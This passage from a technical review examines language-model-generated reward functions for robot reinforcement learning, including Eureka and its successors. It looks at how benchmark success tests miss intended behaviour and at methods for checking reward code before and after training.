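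They also trained two simple legged robots to do six new movements, including flips and waving a leg. These movements had no expert reward to compare with, so the researchers watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed on which had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. Watching the rollouts gives more direct evidence about behaviour than a distance test does, although the researchers were judging a system they had built.

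### Eureka's search

Eureka does without the expert's description. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations, and the prompt combines this with the task description and some general advice on writing rewards. Ma and colleagues then run the following search:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Each returns a total and a separate value for every term.
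2. The system trains one policy on each candidate that runs without errors, and grades it with the fitness function $F$.
3. It selects the candidate with the highest grade and summarises its training as text. The summary lists the value of each term, and of $F$, at regular points during training.
4. GPT-4 receives this candidate and its summary and writes 16 new candidates.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the reward with the highest grade from any round.

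Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per environment, producing up to 400 candidates for each. Sampling 16 at a time also keeps most coding errors from stopping the search. Even if 70% of candidates crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%. In practice, every environment had at least one working candidate in the first round.

The separate values for each term let the model make targeted changes. In one search for a running humanoid, the reward was $e^v + e^h$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. By the end of training, the speed term averaged 204, while the height term had stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height term had little effect, changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$, which would be worth roughly 2.9 and 1.1 at the same speed and height, and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to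 4.37. When Ma and colleagues left the term values out of the feedback and gave the model only $F$, the average normalised score on a group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

The prompt also includes rules for reading the summary. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a term barely changes, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it, and if one term is much larger than the others, the model should rescale that term. These rules are sensible for making a reward easier to train on, but none of them helps the model notice that a policy with a high score is doing something nobody wanted.

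### What the 83% and 52% measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot, and report that its rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties. They also report that Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on all nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 out of 29, or 83%.

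The other headline result is an average normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score for a task is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human}-\text{Sparse}|}$$

where each name stands for the grade of policies trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is $F$ itself. A score of 0 means no better than training directly on $F$, and 1 means as good as the expert's reward. An improvement of 52% corresponds to an average of 1.52.

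A few tasks had extreme scores, such as 11.98 for one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet drawer, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, a single task at 3 adds about seven percentage points to the average improvement, so the 52% average is not Eureka's gain on a typical task. A high score can also reflect a weak expert reward. In their paper on *R2E*, a later search method, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the expert reward for the drawer task, and those policies opened the drawer only about 12% of the time.

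The evaluation was otherwise careful. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each winning reward, which reduces the advantage of a lucky run during the search. They also kept training settings that others had tuned for the expert rewards. But they used $F$ both to select the winning rewards and to measure the final results. The results therefore show that Eureka is good at finding rewards that raise the benchmark score, but they are no better than the benchmark's own test at showing whether the behaviour matches the intended task.

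Some of those tests leave out a great deal:

| Task given to the model | Condition for success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Spout within 5 cm of the bucket | Whether any water comes out |
| Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | Object within 20 cm of the bucket | Whether the object is inside |
| Open a bottle without letting the cap fall | Cap more than 3 cm away | Whether the cap falls |

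In the kettle task, policies trained on the human-written reward succeeded 11% of the time. One round of Eureka, starting from that reward, raised the rate to 91%. The human-written reward has no term for tilting the kettle or moving the water, and the success test checks for neither. The policy may well have poured some water, but the 91% measures how often the spout reached the bucket.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not fully match what people want. In a separate experiment with human feedback, most viewers preferred a humanoid that ran a little slower but more steadily than the one trained with Eureka's best reward.

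### Four errors in a reward for the cube

Suppose a language model receives the instruction "pick up the cube and hold it at the marker". It might write something like this, where the comments mark three possible errors:

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, cube_pos, goal_pos):
    # Unstated requirement: no term for speed or force
    reach = torch.exp(-10 * torch.norm(gripper_pos - cube_pos, dim=1))

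    # Badly scaled weight: 5 points per metre, with no upper limit
    lift = 5.0 * cube_pos[:, 2]

    # Misread variable: do both positions use the same origin?
    place = torch.exp(-10 * torch.norm(goal_pos - cube_pos, dim=1))

    total = reach + lift + place
    return total, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift, "place": place}
```

The fourth error can enter after the function is finished, when the search grades the policy with an incomplete score.

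A reward function can omit a requirement because the user never stated it. The instruction doesn't mention force or speed, so the function doesn't either. A language model may well have learned from its training text that an arm shouldn't slam a cube into the table, but the prompt has to let it add that requirement. Yu and colleagues' prompt for the robot hand includes the advice that the model need not add anything beyond the plan, "such as stopping the robot". Such advice makes the output more predictable but discourages the model from adding what the user forgot.

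**A misread variable.** The place term assumes that both positions use the same origin, but the variable names don't show whether they do. If the simulator measures the marker's position from the robot's base and the cube's position from the centre of the table, the code still runs, but the term is highest when the cube is in the wrong place.

Orientations are even easier to get wrong. Simulators often store an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. One of Eureka's published rewards for turning an object in a robot hand multiplies the current and target quaternions term by term and adds up the results. The sum is 1 or −1 for a perfect match and 0 when the object is half a turn away. The code then replaces this sum $q$ with the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, and computes the reward as $e^{-0.5q}$. A perfect match with a sum of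 1 therefore gets a reward of 1, the same as an object half a turn off. A comment in the code describes the replacement as keeping $q$ between 0 and 1, but $q$ can still be negative, so a perfect match with a sum of −1 gets a reward of 1.65.

Policies trained on this reward still scored 1.45 on the normalised scale, possibly because the reward is highest at the correct orientation. Its values were negatively correlated with those of the human reward, and Ma and colleagues present it as an example of Eureka discovering design principles that may run counter to human intuition. The orientation term looks more like a mistake that did not prevent the policies from learning the task.

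Sometimes the prompt is wrong. In the two-handed benchmark, the prompt describes DoorCloseInward as opening a closed door and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. The success tests require a handle distance below 0.5 for DoorCloseInward and above 0.5 for DoorOpenInward. If this is the distance between the handles of a double door, the tests agree with the task names and contradict the descriptions. Selecting rewards by score can correct such an error, because a reward that follows the mistaken description will score low. If the test is wrong, however, selection will favor rewards that depart from a correct description.

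**A badly scaled weight.** Suppose the marker is 20 cm above the cube, whose centre starts 2 cm above the table. An arm that holds the cube at the marker earns about 1 for reaching, 1.1 for lifting and 1 for placing, or 3.1 per step. An arm that raises the cube to 70 cm loses nearly all of the placing reward but earns 3.5 for lifting, for a total of about 4.5. Holding the cube at any point more than about 16 cm directly above the marker earns more than holding it at the marker. A lifting weight of 1 looks as reasonable on the page as a weight of 5, but with it the cube would have to rise about a metre above the marker before this happened.

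**Selection on an incomplete score.** Suppose training finds the policy that lifts the cube too high, and the cube passes through the marker on its way up. A benchmark that counts success at any step gives this policy a perfect score, as it would the arm that drops the cube, so a search like Eureka's will keep the reward function that produced it. The term values would show the placing term close to zero for most of the episode, and GPT-4 might notice that the lifting term is much larger and reduce it. But it would do this to balance the terms, and the search wouldn't select the revised reward over the original unless it scored higher.

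An error in the code doesn't necessarily lower the score. In another of Eureka's searches with the robot hand, the best reward from the first round had a score of 9.29. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. The penalty applies when the object's speed $\omega$ exceeds 5, and its size is

$$e^{-10(\omega-5)}.$$

The exponent has the wrong sign. Just above the threshold, the penalty is almost 1, as large as the maximum orientation reward. At a speed of 5.1 it is 0.37, and at 6 it is less than 0.0001, so an object spinning very fast receives almost no penalty. The score still rose to 10.43. Each of these scores came from a single training run, so the increase may have been chance, but either way no one could have told from the score that the new term did the opposite of what its name suggests.

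### From simulation to a real robot

Yu and colleagues found that their controller produced fast, dynamic movements that real robots couldn't perform. Before using a real arm, they designed and added a term that encourages steady motion, partly by penalising the hand for moving faster than a set speed. The language model couldn't have inferred this term from the task description, and leaving it out carried no penalty in the simulator.

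Xie and colleagues also moved policies for picking up a cube and stacking one cube on another from simulation to a real arm. A depth camera and an image-segmentation model estimated where the objects were. The transfer needed some calibration and random noise. The researchers showed the arm completing both tasks in images and videos.

DrEureka (2024), a follow-up to Eureka by several of the same researchers, added a safety instruction to the language model's prompt. A reward that produces fast running in simulation may also produce violent or jerky movements. With the instruction, the model can include terms that limit such movements from the start. Jena and colleagues list DrEureka among the systems tested on a real robot and Eureka among those tested in simulation.

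A safety instruction in the prompt states a requirement that would otherwise be left out, but it covers only the dangers that someone thought to mention. Its effect can also be lost when a search chooses among candidate reward functions. If the search grades them on speed alone, a candidate with a strong limit on jerky motion will tend to lose to one with a weak limit, even when both follow the instruction. The safety requirement therefore needs to be part of the grade as well as the prompt.

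### Later searches

Several newer methods keep Eureka's basic loop but change how the search proposes and reuses rewards. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. R\* (2025) recombines parts of different reward programs and tunes their parameters using preferences, and RF-Agent (2026) organises the search as a tree, using Monte Carlo tree search.

MLREF stores individual reward terms in a pool and builds each new reward as a weighted sum of them. If a round goes badly, it returns to the previous pool. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF outperformed earlier methods by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation, across 17 tasks.

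MLREF sets the weights partly from the language model's opinion of each term and partly from how closely the term's value tracks task performance during training. This is a reasonable way to find terms that raise the score, but it can undervalue requirements that the score leaves out. For example, a term for gentle handling may be unrelated to the success rate, or may even reduce it. The term will then lose weight or drop out of the reward unless the language model rates it highly enough to compensate.

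R²E, by Chang and colleagues, uses a language model in three roles. One proposes unusual rewards, another makes cautious improvements and a third combines successful rewards. Each round builds on the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka uses only the best candidate from the round before, even if an earlier one was better.

Chang and colleagues compared the methods on six Isaac Gym tasks, using the same language model for each. Their average scores use nearly the same normalisation as Eureka's but without the limit of 3. Applying that limit to their results changes the picture considerably:

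| Method | Drawer task | Reported average, six tasks | Average with scores limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 3.10 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| REvolve | 5.87 | 1.85 | 1.49 |
| RF-Agent | 6.63 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| R²E | 8.13 | 2.49 | 1.64 |

Chang and colleagues also ran REvolve, another evolutionary search, with automated feedback instead of its usual human feedback. Its six task results average about 1.97 without the limit, not the reported 1.85. With the limit, R²E still comes first, but its lead over Eureka shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.2, and REvolve ends up only slightly ahead of Eureka. Most of the reported difference comes from the drawer task, where the expert reward that sets the scale works poorly. In the same comparison, Eureka did worse than the expert reward at turning an object with the Shadow Hand, although Ma and colleagues had found it at least as good on that task. The two studies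 used different language models, so the result may depend on the model, the search or both.

More searching also produced higher scores. After one round of 16 candidates, R²E's best reward for pulling the cap off a pen gave a 39% success rate. Five rounds raised this to 90% and seven to 92%. The success test measures only the distance between the cap and the pen, so these figures don't show whether the hands also got better at opening pens without bending them or flinging the cap away.

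Neither R²E nor MLREF includes a separate measure of behaviour in its search. R²E selects rewards by success rate or another benchmark metric, and its main results use the same measures. MLREF defines the best reward as the one whose policy has the highest task performance. In their comparison, Chang and colleagues also judge RF-Agent by benchmark score alone.

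## Checking reward code before training

Eureka tests a candidate reward by training a policy on it, which takes up to 80 training runs per search. Other checks take less compute because they need no new training, though some need recordings of earlier rollouts. The simplest check runs the reward code once on made-up inputs, and the most demanding compares the code with a second reward function that someone already trusts.

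### Running the code

The least demanding check needs only the code and some dummy inputs. In a typical version, from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a program runs each candidate, checks the shape and type of its output, and sends any failure back to the language model to fix. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also use a sandbox, an isolated space where the code can call only a short list of harmless functions such as `abs`, `min` and `max`. If the code crashes, the model gets up to three more attempts.

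*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that discards code that crashes and requests a new version, because a model asked to fix an error may also change the logic of the reward. Averaged over 12 manipulation tasks, the share of code that failed to run was 12% for CARD, 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward. It was 6% for the system of Yu and colleagues, in which the model sets parameters for terms that people wrote. Xie and colleagues had reported a 10% error rate for Text2Reward before repairs, so these figures probably depend a lot on the model, the prompt and the tasks.

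None of this tests whether the code rewards the right thing. The same gap exists in how programs that monitor a robot while it works are checked. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes one system, Code-as-Monitor, which confirms that each generated monitor runs but doesn't compare it with the task's requirements.

Testing the function on a few hand-made inputs can catch more errors. In the earlier reward for the cube, the two positions might have used different origins. A tester can check this by putting the cube exactly at the marker in the simulator and calling the function. The placing term should then equal 1. Tests of this kind would also catch the published Eureka reward that gives two different values for the same perfect orientation, and the one whose penalty for fast spinning has the wrong sign in its exponent.

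Such tests take seconds and catch misread variables, one of the two main faults that Wang, Tang and colleagues found in the generated rewards they audited. But someone has to know the right answer for each input, and the tests won't reveal a missing term that nobody thought of.

### Reading the code

A person with the code, a description of the task and some idea of how the robot might behave can judge whether the reward measures the right thing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list eight sanity checks for this purpose. They wrote them with cars in mind, but each has an equivalent for the cube:

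| What to look for | Example for the cube |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A bonus for keeping the gripper near the cube |
| Rankings that people would reject | Throwing the cube earns more than holding it |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | A fast carry that often drops the cube earns more than a slow, safe one |
| Loopholes that training can find | Hovering to collect the bonus |
| Missing attributes | No term for force |
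| Redundant attributes | Lifting and placing terms that both pay for height |
| Design by trial and error | Weights tuned until one algorithm succeeded |
| Incomplete description of the problem | No stated time limit or discount |

A failure on any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault. Failures on the last four are warnings.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on learning to drive. At least 13 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. The researchers studied ten of the papers closely, usually by contacting the people who wrote them. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that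 crashes a higher total than the parked car.

The other two passed that check but failed the one on risk, which asks how many crashes a reward function will tolerate before parking scores higher. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90. If $p$ is the share of trips that end well, driving and parking score the same when

$$10p - 90(1-p) = 0,$$

so $p$ is 0.9. A car that crashes on one trip in twenty therefore scores higher than a parked one. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for all nine reward functions and converted it to kilometres per collision. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety isn't the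 standard.)

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an untrained car never to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error, a process that Eureka automates. Knox and colleagues allow this for a shaping reward, provided that the true measure of the task stays fixed. Eureka arguably meets this condition, because its fitness function $F$ doesn't change during the search. If so, a person should read $F$ most carefully. The success test for pouring from a kettle would fail the check for missing attributes, because it doesn't measure the water.

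Checking reward code by reading it doesn't scale well. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to verify by hand that a reward never encourages unwanted behaviour in a setting as complex as driving. A search that produces up to 80 candidates makes this harder, although a person could limit their reading to the finalists.

### Ranking recorded rollouts

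Once someone has recorded a few rollouts and ranked them, a program can compute each rollout's total reward under the candidate reward function and compare the resulting order with the person's. This is fast because the program only has to process stored states and actions.

In the first of three fifty-step recordings of the cube task, the arm reaches the cube in five steps, lifts it 20 cm to the marker and holds it there. In the second, it reaches the cube just as quickly but only hovers beside it. In the third, it spends ten steps beside the cube, then throws it 80 cm into the air, and the cube lands on the table a metre away. Most people would rank the recordings in that order, from best to worst.

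Now suppose a candidate reward pays 0.1 for each step the gripper spends within 5 cm of the cube, plus 40 points for every metre the cube rises. It charges nothing when the cube falls. Leaving out the discount, the totals are in the middle column:

| Rollout | Pays for rising only | Also charges for falling |
|---|---|---|
| Lift and hold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Hover | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Throw | 33 | 1 |

The throw ranks first, and 32 of its 33 points come from height. The reward gives points for raising the cube but takes none away when it falls, the same mistake that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. Subtracting 40 points for every metre the cube falls fixes this. The throw then keeps only its one point for proximity, and the ranking matches the person's.

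CARD uses a test like this to decide whether a revised reward deserves a training run. It compares successful rollouts, $\tau^+$, with failed ones, $\tau^-$, and calls a reward order-preserving if

$$\min_{\tau^+}\frac{1}{|\tau^+|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau^-}\frac{1}{|\tau^-|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in a rollout. In words, the worst success must earn more per step than the best failure. In practice CARD accepts a reward if successes beat failures often enough, with a threshold of 0.8 in the experiments. The flawed cube reward puts the one success above only one of the two failures, which gives 0.5, so CARD would skip the training run and send the score and two of the rollouts back to the language model. The repaired reward gets 1 and passes.

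CARD can't test the first candidate reward function before training, because it has no rollouts until a policy has produced some. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the final policies did about as well as policies trained on expert rewards, or better. CARD used about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

This test can still let a bad reward through. It takes its labels from the benchmark's success test, so it would count the humanoid's thrown package as a success. A model can also satisfy it without fixing anything else, because a large enough bonus for success ranks successes above failures whatever the other terms do. In a door-unlocking task, though, the model responded to the ranking feedback by adding a bonus of 10 for success, which raised the success rate considerably.

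Dividing a rollout's reward by its length causes another problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues did this because many episodes end at success, which lets a failed rollout collect more reward just by lasting longer. But training maximises the total. The reward in the earlier example gives 0.1 per step near the cube and 5 for a lift that ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99, an arm that hovers near the cube for 200 steps collects about 8.7, while an arm that lifts at once collects 5, so training favours hovering. Per step, hovering is worth about 0.04 and lifting is worth 5, so the reward easily passes CARD's test despite this fault.

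### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how far a reward function agrees with a person's ranking, using the same discounted return that training maximises. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would therefore catch the profitable hover, provided that someone had recorded it. Its formula is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

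$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ counts the pairs of rollouts that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means full disagreement. The flawed cube reward agrees with the person on one pair and disagrees on two, for a score of −0.33, while the repaired one scores 1. The person doesn't have to compare every pair. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if episodes run indefinitely and the rollouts in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

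Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a smaller version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. Participants saw 12 ranked rollouts and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They made these choices with the code alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

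| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| Code and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Code, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

With the code alone, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. This is discouraging for inspection by eye, since the participants were practitioners reading short formulas for a very small world. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference wasn't statistically significant and doesn't account for the time needed to rank the rollouts.

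The study used the task's exact measure of success in place of a human expert's ranking, so the result shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right. A real expert might rank carelessly or fail to notice that an arm is gripping too hard. The number of rollouts seems to be less of a problem, since scores from 12 rollouts correlated highly with scores from 1,200 in this small domain.

Other systems need less human input. PROF, by Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), needs only one expert rollout and a set of unlabelled recordings. It makes noisy copies of the expert rollout by randomly disturbing the recorded states and actions. It then scores a reward function by averaging the share of unlabelled recordings that earn no more than the expert rollout (within a small tolerance) and the share of noisy copies that earn less. This can reject a reward function without any training, but it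 relies on the expert rollout being at least as good as every unlabelled recording.

The coding agents in *ENPIRE* (2026) write reward functions for real robots. These functions return only success or failure, and the agents tune them to classify a few minutes of recorded attempts correctly. For inserting a pin, the function combined visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. For a zip tie, it used two camera views to avoid false positives like the gripper that only appeared to grasp its object.

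### EPIC and the need for a trusted reward

Rankings of whole rollouts say little about which steps a reward gets wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare two reward functions step by step with a distance called EPIC. It takes in both functions and a large sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Two reward functions can differ only by potential-based shaping, so EPIC first removes any such shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with

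$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential that a designer added to the reward appears again in the averages with the opposite sign and cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over the sample and converts it to a distance:

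$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC can catch faults that would not show up even after training. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on either ranking goes to A, so its rollouts don't reveal the error. If A is out of reach on the real robot, the policy trained on the wrong reward goes to C, the user's last choice. EPIC compares the reward functions directly, so it can detect the different ordering of B and C before training.

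Checking a candidate reward by its distance requires a reference reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and a designer who had one could often train on it directly. A benchmark's reference reward is a poor substitute because it is also a proxy. Some of Eureka's best-scoring rewards correlated negatively with the human-written ones, so a large distance from the reference might mean that the candidate is wrong or that it is better. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards produced by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weaker evidence among sixteen candidates from one language model and one prompt, because they could all share a mistake.

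With a trusted reward, EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, the amount of true return lost by training on the other reward. For the best policies under each reward,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ measures how poorly the sample covers what those policies do, and it grows when they often make transitions that are rare in the sample. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is at most 16 points out of a possible 100 when $K$ is 1. When $K$ is 10, the bound can reach 160, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 100.

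Later work found further limits of EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the environment allows. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random states in EPIC's first step can form transitions that never occur in practice, and a learned reward may give meaningless values for those transitions.

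### Behaviour outside the recordings

The checks on recordings all cover only recorded behaviour, but training can find high reward in behaviour that nobody recorded. The repaired cube reward agreed perfectly with the person on three rollouts. But an arm that raises the cube by 70 cm, far above the marker, would earn 32.5 points under it, compared with 12.5 for the correct hold, and training would find this behaviour quickly.

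Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. They tested it in a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences. Distances are multiplied by 1,000, and a return closer to zero is better.

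| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, expert rollouts | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On expert rollouts, EPIC did not distinguish Mirage from the true reward. On random rollouts, Mirage scored better than the learned reward, even though training on the learned reward produced a good policy and training on Mirage produced a terrible one. Only the mixture of expert and random movement visited the spot where Mirage was wrong often enough for EPIC to detect the error.

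Mirage is an artificial case, but the same thing also happens unintentionally. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two robot rollouts was better, using about 52,000 ranked pairs per task. They tested each network on new pairs, then used it as the reward for training policies.

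| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher totals than the good ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. Under the learned reward for the reaching task, a policy that folded its arm and spun earned 45, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3.4. A learned reward can therefore have a low error rate on recordings and still lead to very high regret, because the error rate is an average over the recorded behaviour, and a policy can spend its whole episode in the small region where the reward is wrong.

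These rewards were networks. A short program is less likely to give strange values in unusual states, but it can contain the same mistakes. In the feeding task, the network had learned to reward the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's instead of its absolute value. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where the two agree. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A language model that left out a call to `abs` would produce the same reward, which would pass any ranking test on those recordings. Someone reading the code might notice the omission, which is one reason to read code even after it passes.

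More varied recordings improve the check. Muslimani and colleagues recorded agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the set included several kinds of bad behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same coefficient on rollouts from a policy trained on the true reward. These rollouts range from clumsy to skilled, but they are unlikely to include the behaviour a policy would learn from a flawed reward.

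The most useful recordings probably come from policies that have exploited an earlier candidate. Adding a recording of the arm that lifts too high would expose the fault in the repaired cube reward, and rewarding the cube's approach to the marker instead of its height would fix it. But with no discount, an arm that hovers until the last second and then lifts the cube to the marker would still get the same 12.5 points as one that holds it there for two seconds. Somebody would have to train a policy and watch it before knowing to record that behavior.

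## Judging the trained behaviour: human reviewers and vision-language models

Even when a reward function looks right on reading and ranks every recording correctly, someone still has to watch the policy it trains. Reviewers can describe what looks wrong, and a language model then revises the code. They can also choose the policies they prefer, and a search then keeps the reward functions that trained those policies.

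### Turning comments into code

Text2Reward can revise its reward functions in response to human feedback. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) describes Text2Reward as a greedy search in which the system writes one function per round, checks whether it improves on the previous one, and repeats.

Ma and colleagues tried something similar with Eureka and published the whole exchange. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic training summary. The researchers kept the comments colloquial to show that the method doesn't require expertise.

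| What the person saw | What the person asked for | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping forward from a squat | Running | Added terms for alternating legs, feet on the ground and an upright torso |
| A duck walk with a low torso | Upright running | Doubled the upright term, penalised a low torso, rewarded height |
| Hopping on one foot | Upright running | Penalised uneven leg use and fast rotation, but dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward |
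| The low-torso penalty missing from the code | The penalty back | Restored the penalty, but not the height reward |

A squat jump can cover ground quickly, so a score based on forward speed gives little reason to reject it. A person can see the problem in a few seconds of video. The last comment came from reading the code. The reviewer noticed that one term had disappeared but didn't ask for the other one back.

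Some of the new terms don't measure what GPT-4 described in its comments. The term meant to reward alternating legs is $|a-b|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the positions of two joints at a single moment, on a scale from −1 to 1. A robot that holds the joints apart without moving them earns as much as one that alternates them. The later penalty for uneven leg use is $|a+b-1|$, which is zero when one joint is at 1 and the other at 0. Holding that pose earns the maximum of 1 point from the two terms combined, while holding both joints at 0.5 earns nothing.

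The penalty for having both feet off the ground has a different bug. The code sums the count over all simulated robots in the batch, so each robot is penalized for what the others do. The two values it reads also appear to be forces on joints, not contacts with the ground.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless saw the gait become safer and more stable. The terms for an upright torso may have caused most of this improvement. Watching videos and reading code catch different problems, because a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect the faulty terms from the videos alone and would have struggled to predict a duck walk from the code alone.

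The researchers showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatically selected reward. The students had no part in the research, and their knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran about a quarter slower.

If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But all 20 judged the same two videos, of one robot doing one task, so the vote is better evidence about those two clips than about how often human comments help.

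### Letting people select the rewards

Eureka normally needs a fitness function $F$ to choose between candidate reward functions. Hazra and colleagues object that a designer who could write a good measure of driving could arguably write a good reward for it too. People can often recognise good driving without being able to define it, so REvolve has them compare policies and uses their answers as the fitness score.

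Each generation of the search goes like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. After the first generation, it either changes one term of an existing reward or combines terms from two.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward and records videos of 30 to 40 seconds.
3. Ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos. They choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
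4. A rating system turns the choices into scores, and the ticked comments go into GPT-4's next prompt.
5. The search keeps a new reward if its score at least matches the average of its group. There are 13 groups, which evolve separately with occasional exchanges, so that one early favourite doesn't take over.

The rating system is Elo, which comes from chess. Everyone starts at 1,500 points, and a winner takes points from the loser, with more changing hands after an upset. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer policy A, with rating $R_A$, to policy B, with rating $R_B$, is

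$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Hazra and colleagues ran seven generations on each of three simulated tasks: driving a car, running with a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. They also ran Eureka with human feedback, and ran both searches with automatic feedback and a hand-written fitness score. A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method.

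| Source of the policy | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

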